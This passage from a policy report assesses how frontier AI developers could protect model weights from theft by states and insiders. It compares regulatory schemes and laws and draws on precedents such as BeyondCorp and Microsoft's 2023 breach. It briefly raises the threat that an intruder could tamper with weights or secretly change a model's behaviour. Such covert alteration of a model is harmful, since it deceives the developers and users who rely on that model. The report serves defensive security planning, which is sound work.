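| Authorisation for federal use | Agencies buy AI only from developers that pass an outside assessment | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers agree on rules, and a joint body certifies those that pass an audit | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
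| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence and expertise; companies choose their own practices | Low | Low | Low |

These are judgements based on other industries, because nobody has tried all four options on AI developers. If developers can leave a scheme, whoever runs it has to keep the requirements mild enough that they stay. Only compulsory rules avoid this problem, so Mitch and colleagues think the first option has the best chance of producing defences against states. Its penalties could include suspending a developer's operations.

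Critics of strict rules usually object that they favour large companies, as in defence contracting. Mitch and colleagues add that small firms often have no security team, and that the costs continue after the first assessment. The federal cloud programme reduces this problem by setting three levels of requirements, based on how much damage a breach could do.

This objection is weaker for model weights, because a rule limited to the most capable models would apply to companies that can already pay for enormous computing power. But a new developer with plenty of investors and few employees could still struggle, because a shielded building costs about the same whether the company employs 50 people or 5,000. Shared secure facilities might help, though they would put several developers' weights in one place.

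Falling behind foreign rivals is a harder problem. Rules that apply to all American developers stop them from gaining an advantage over one another by neglecting security, but do not slow developers in China. Mitch and colleagues accept that overly strict requirements could hurt American competitiveness.

A country can also lose its lead through weak security. Suppose that a set of controls delays a developer by two weeks a year, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The controls save more time than they take if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than about 8 percentage points. That reduction is easy to achieve for a developer that a capable state could rob almost at will, but hard for one whose risk is already low. This calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model.

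The United States is now closest to the fourth option, with outside auditors added. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could grow into the third option. The Pentagon's framework would resemble the second if it included real outside assessments. The EU has gone furthest towards the first.

### How the pressures compare

The ratings below are for protecting weights from thieves and insiders. A law that scores poorly here may do well at something else.

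| Pressure | Specific security level? | Who checks? | What happens on failure? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weak: developer sets its own | Weak: attorney general, with no required audit | Weak: up to $1 million per violation | Strong: in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weak: similar to California | Partial: new state office | Weak: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Strong: January 2027 |
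| Illinois's SB 315 | Weak: similar to California | Partial: independent auditor every year | Partial: state can enforce the law | Weak: audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partial: "adequate" protection; Code covers insiders | Strong: European Commission | Strong: up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Strong: enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Weak: concerns models' behaviour | Partial: auditor chosen by the developer | Weak: embarrassment | Strong: December 2026 and January 2027 |
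| US defence procurement | Weak so far: framework covers theft and insiders but names no RAND level | Weak so far: may rely on self-attestation | Partial: loss of contracts | Weak: no date for contractors |
| Cyber insurance | Weak: mostly ordinary good practice | Weak: often only after a loss | Partial: loss of cover | Partial: when a policy starts or renews |
| Investor disclosure | Weak: requires honesty, not security | Partial: SEC, shareholders and courts | Partial: damages, as Alphabet paid | Strong: already applies to listed developers |
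| SL5 draft standard | Strong: the highest RAND level | Weak: nobody | Weak: nothing | Weak: aims for 2028 or 2029 |

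## Are AI developers different from organisations that failed to adopt?

No American law or customer yet forces an AI developer to reach a particular security level, so its security depends largely on whether it will do more by choice than other organisations have. AI developers start with some advantages. The walking club that put off HTTPS and the small contractor that struggled with the Pentagon's rules had little money or expertise to spare, while Google and OpenAI have far more of both.

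### What developers have in their favour

A handful of companies hold most of the model weights worth stealing, so a few boards of directors could protect nearly all of them. HTTPS, by contrast, had to reach millions of websites, and encrypted email needed both people in every conversation to install something. Access to model weights is also easier to restrict than access to a hospital's records, which nurses and clerks need all day on thousands of machines. Most AI researchers can use a model without opening the weights file.

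AI developers would be protecting their own product, whereas many companies that suffer breaches lose mainly their customers' data. Developers' commercial interest in security may also grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate AI research, a model's value will come more from the research it does inside the company than from paying customers. A thief could use such a model to catch up with its owner. The developer would therefore lose more from a theft and should be willing to spend more to prevent one, although the public would lose more too.

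AI also helps defenders find flaws. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes a system that uses several AI models to scan for vulnerabilities. AI developers can use their own best models before anyone else, so for a while they can search their systems with a better tool than most attackers have. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving defenders free tools, and money and expertise where they need them, but the leading AI developers already have tools, money and expertise.

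Google and Microsoft had most of these advantages when hackers linked to China broke into them. Their responses are the closest precedents for what a rich, skilled technology company does about a threat from a state.

### Google after Operation Aurora

Operation Aurora was a 2009 hacking campaign against more than two dozen companies, including Google. RAND cites it as a case of targeted phishing that compromised trade secrets. Google responded in part by requiring employees to have a business case for using Windows, according to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*.

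The larger change was BeyondCorp, a system for controlling access to internal services, which Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* dates to 2010. Until then, a computer on the office network could reach those services directly, and employees elsewhere joined the network through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet. An intruder who took over one computer on the network was therefore well placed to reach others. Under BeyondCorp, a computer gets no extra access for being on the office network. Each request goes through a gateway that checks the user and the device and encrypts the traffic.

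The change took years, according to Google engineers (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017, *Migrating to BeyondCorp*). Google first had to put a digital certificate on every device and make the network check it. It took several more years before the network could decide what to allow based on detailed information about each device. To avoid interrupting work, Google ran a simulator on employees' computers that recorded which connections the new rules would block. It moved a computer to the new network only when the record suggested its user could keep working. Once most internal web applications were behind the gateway, Google moved more than half of its computers this way within a year.

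Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall (2023) report in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* that the last 20 percent of the migration took disproportionate effort. Some financial and physical security work depended on software that could not use the gateway, so Google let employees exempt themselves by choosing from a list of known problems. Gonçalves and colleagues say that management support then waned, the remaining work was short of money, and Google shut down the analysis that had identified who needed help. The number of exempted users grew. A later effort moved many of them off the old network, but in 2023 some still relied on a VPN, 13 years after the project began.

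Google does not appear to have published the cost of BeyondCorp. Peck and colleagues say only that, by rough estimates, the productivity gains easily outweighed it. Employees no longer needed a VPN to use internal web applications from home, and *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) lists productivity among the original motives. So BeyondCorp shows that a large technology company will spend years on security that also makes work easier. It is weaker evidence that such a company would adopt two-party approval or isolated networks, which make work slower.

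BeyondCorp did not stop Linwei Ding from taking Google's chip secrets, because it checks whether an employee is entitled to see something and Ding usually was.

Google is also a favourable example, because it is the Aurora victim best known for what it did afterwards. Dark Reading's *9 Years After* describes another organisation that made similar changes and was "still not done changing" nine years later. Most of the other victims have no comparable public record.

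### Microsoft after the 2023 email theft

The hackers who stole American officials' email from Microsoft in 2023 belonged to a group that security companies link to Aurora. They read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks.

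The stolen signing key is one of the closest precedents for stolen weights. It was a single digital secret that gave its holder enormous power, and the hackers needed only a copy. Microsoft learned of the theft only after the State Department noticed odd activity in a log that came with a premium Microsoft service. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

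The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. Those companies were in the same business and faced similar attackers, so Microsoft's money and expertise had not been enough to make it adopt the same controls.

The board suggested that Microsoft consider putting new features aside until its security had improved substantially. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (May 2024) promised to put security before all other features and to base part of senior leaders' pay on meeting security goals. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that this part was a third of the "individual performance" portion of their bonuses, so an executive who did badly on security could still earn at least two thirds of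 the bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, as Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports.

By April 2025 Microsoft put the work that followed at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $12 billion. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers in April 2026 was far smaller, but Anthropic is a much smaller company with far less old software to repair.

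Even so, most of Microsoft's security objectives were unfinished in July 2026, when it reported that three had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If the total is still the 28 it listed in 2025, Microsoft had finished about one in nine, more than two years after promising to put security first. These are also Microsoft's own assessments, and they do not measure whether break-ins have become rarer.

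Google and Microsoft made their largest known security changes after they were attacked. Google could still close the old routes into its network, and Microsoft could revoke the stolen key. An AI developer that waits for a similar attack before making changes will have no way to revoke its model weights if they are stolen.

### What counts against them

Google rebuilt access to a network it already ran, but AI developers are adding data centres so quickly, and from so many suppliers, that they have to secure new sites before they have finished securing the old ones. They also have a lot of software to check. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 framework, notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading developers' code can run to billions of lines.

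Research habits are another obstacle. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, described her dealings with the developers in a May 2025 talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*). She said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which breaks one of RAND's rules for SL2. She thought that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce developers' productivity too much, and that government clearances took too long to be workable. Many of the developers' technical staff are not American citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote, guarded site. These are informal impressions, but they come from someone who wants stronger security and has to persuade developers to accept it.

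Competition makes slow security projects less attractive to AI developers. Google needed several years for the basics of BeyondCorp, while a developer's lead over its rivals may last only months. A facility that takes three years to build will protect models that do not exist yet, and building it uses money and staff that could improve the next release.

Microsoft says that attackers, too, already use leading AI models to find flaws and combine them into a route through a company's defences. Nevo expects attackers to exploit new tools faster than defenders, who often have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate its rollout. AI developers should be able to adopt these tools faster than a hospital or a power company, but they will still have to fix the flaws they find, and better scanners will not prevent employees from taking bribes.

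The advantages therefore help most with ordinary good practice, where the main needs are money and skill, and less with controls that slow research.

### Can a company stop a top state by itself?

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and other organisations for *AI Security Priorities*, and reached a similar conclusion, that states pose threats no single company can address alone. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from their recommendations. A co-founder of Irregular also helped write RAND's 2024 report, so the two reports are not independent.

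One reason is the number of separate defences required. RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a leading state may know of many software flaws that the defender doesn't. If each layer independently stops half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 gets through four layers and one in 256 gets through eight. But a flaw shared by several layers, or an administrator who can switch them off, would greatly increase the attacker's chances.

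A company also lacks some things that only a government can provide, such as classified intelligence about who is planning a theft. Nor can a developer deter a foreign government by threatening retaliation. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important priority.

Developers have a motive to accept this argument, since it gives them a reason not to try. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement on SL5 when it explained why it no longer promised to provide such strong protection on its own. But it also said it had met its ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, so developers cannot use the argument to justify failing to protect their models against criminals. Whether developers can reach SL4 is more disputed. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights from states within about two years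 without something close to a pause, but RAND designed SL4 for companies to implement and expected one of the level's main measures, confidential computing, to become feasible soon.

Others think a national effort could reach SL5. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year government programme, with the White House coordinating the agencies involved. It would begin with small secure sites that could run finished models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also secure a model that proved dangerous after training. The government would then build and own full-scale facilities, which private partners would help run, much as they do the national laboratories.

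Nevo estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Suppose they cost $30 billion and a theft would do $100 billion of harm. The facilities would be worth building if they prevented a theft that was at least 30 percent likely during their lifetime. A developer that would itself lose only $10 billion would not pay for them even if a theft were certain. Some of the money would buy computing power that developers need anyway, so the extra cost of security would be lower, but nobody has published a good estimate of it. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends a small pilot partly to find out the cost. There is no reliable public estimate of the cost of SL4 either.

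*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also expresses hope about a partnership between government and industry, but warns that SL5 could take five years of research. In 2025, Thiergart thought the work was about three years late but still possible, and that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive.

Government help would not guarantee success. The NSA had classified intelligence, vetted staff and ample money, but after Snowden's leak it could not show that it had reduced the number of people with powerful access. A national programme would need inspectors from outside the agency running it.

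### Do open-weight models make theft matter less?

Some AI developers publish their models' weights. If these open-weight models are only a few months behind the best private ones, stealing a private model gives the thief a lead of a few months at most, and spending billions to prevent the theft may seem pointless.

Estimates of the gap vary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. More recently, IAPS put China's AI developers roughly seven to eight months behind the leading American ones. The IAPS figure includes models whose weights are private, so it is only a rough guide to how far behind the models anyone can download are.

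The argument is sound for older models. Once a free model is as good as a private one in every way that matters, stealing the private one achieves little, so a developer may not have to guard a model for very long. A server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example, would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for centuries. If the developer only needs to delay a thief for eight months, and a copy a tenth of that size would be useful, the limit could be about 17 megabytes an hour, which is roughly 40 times higher and much easier for researchers to work with.

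But these estimates usually start from models that the public can use. A developer may have a better one that it has not released, as Anthropic did with Model 2. If the gap between public models is eight months and the developer has been using a new model privately for four, a thief gains about a year. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues for protecting such models in particular. They could also speed up a thief's own research the most.

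A lead of a few months can matter a great deal even for a released model. When a model becomes much better at finding software flaws, its developer can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. If the model were stolen at the start of that period, defenders would lose that time. Open-weight models that are close behind at most tasks may also be much further behind at one dangerous skill, so the overall gap can be a poor guide to how much a theft would matter.

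The gap could also widen, for example if the companies that publish weights stopped doing so. A developer that had neglected security because rivals were close behind would then not have time to build a shielded facility.

Thiergart gives another reason to secure models even if China catches up. Two evenly matched countries have more reason to sabotage each other, because a setback of weeks or months could decide who leads. An intruder who can reach the weights might damage them or secretly change how the model behaves. Two-party approval and strict control over which software can run help against this, but limits on outgoing data do little.

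### Which older case fits each control?

Asking whether AI developers resemble earlier organisations gives different answers for different controls. The table matches each main control with its closest precedent.

| Control | Closest older case | What happened there | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys | Google's keys for its own staff | Everyone used them once Google required it | Very well |
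| Prompt updates and no forgotten systems | Patching after Heartbleed; Microsoft's old test account | Many systems stayed exposed | Well |
| Checks on every user and device | BeyondCorp | Most staff moved, but exceptions lasted for years | Well |
| Fewer people with access to weights | The NSA's privileged users | The number rose | Well, though developers are smaller |
| Two-party approval | The NSA's two-person rule; missile crews | Partly done at the NSA; lasting in missile silos | Depends on whether the work already needs two people |
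| Limits on outgoing data | WhatsApp's automatic encryption | It reached everyone because users had nothing to do | Partly: researchers who move large files will notice |
| Vetting and monitoring | Military and intelligence staff | It missed Manning, Snowden and Teixeira | Partly: developers lack the government's powers |
| Confidential computing | Post-quantum key agreement in browsers | It spread once a few large suppliers built it in | Partly: it may need new chips |
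| Isolated sites and purpose-built hardware | Nuclear weapons sites | Controls lasted under government orders and inspection | Poorly: developers would have to start by choice |

Algorithmic insights are much like ordinary trade secrets, and that precedent is discouraging: Ding took trade secrets from Google, and nobody noticed for over a year. Signing keys are a looser precedent for model weights. Companies can keep a signing key in a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without ever releasing it, and RAND wants engineers to develop something similar for AI models. But unlike a key, which is tiny and rarely changes, a leading model's weights fill terabytes, have to be spread across many chips while the model runs, and change constantly during training.

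A missile or a bank vault also stays valuable for longer than model weights do. Governments can justify an expensive building because it will guard the same kind of weapon for decades. A developer's building would guard a series of models, each of which may be outdated within a year or two, so to justify the expense the developer would have to believe that the later models will be worth stealing.

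Banks also find it easier to learn what protects them because fraud is common. They can see within months whether a new card or terminal has reduced their losses. AI developers have very few known thefts of model weights to learn from, so they have to rely on staged attacks by their own staff or outside testers to find out whether their controls work.
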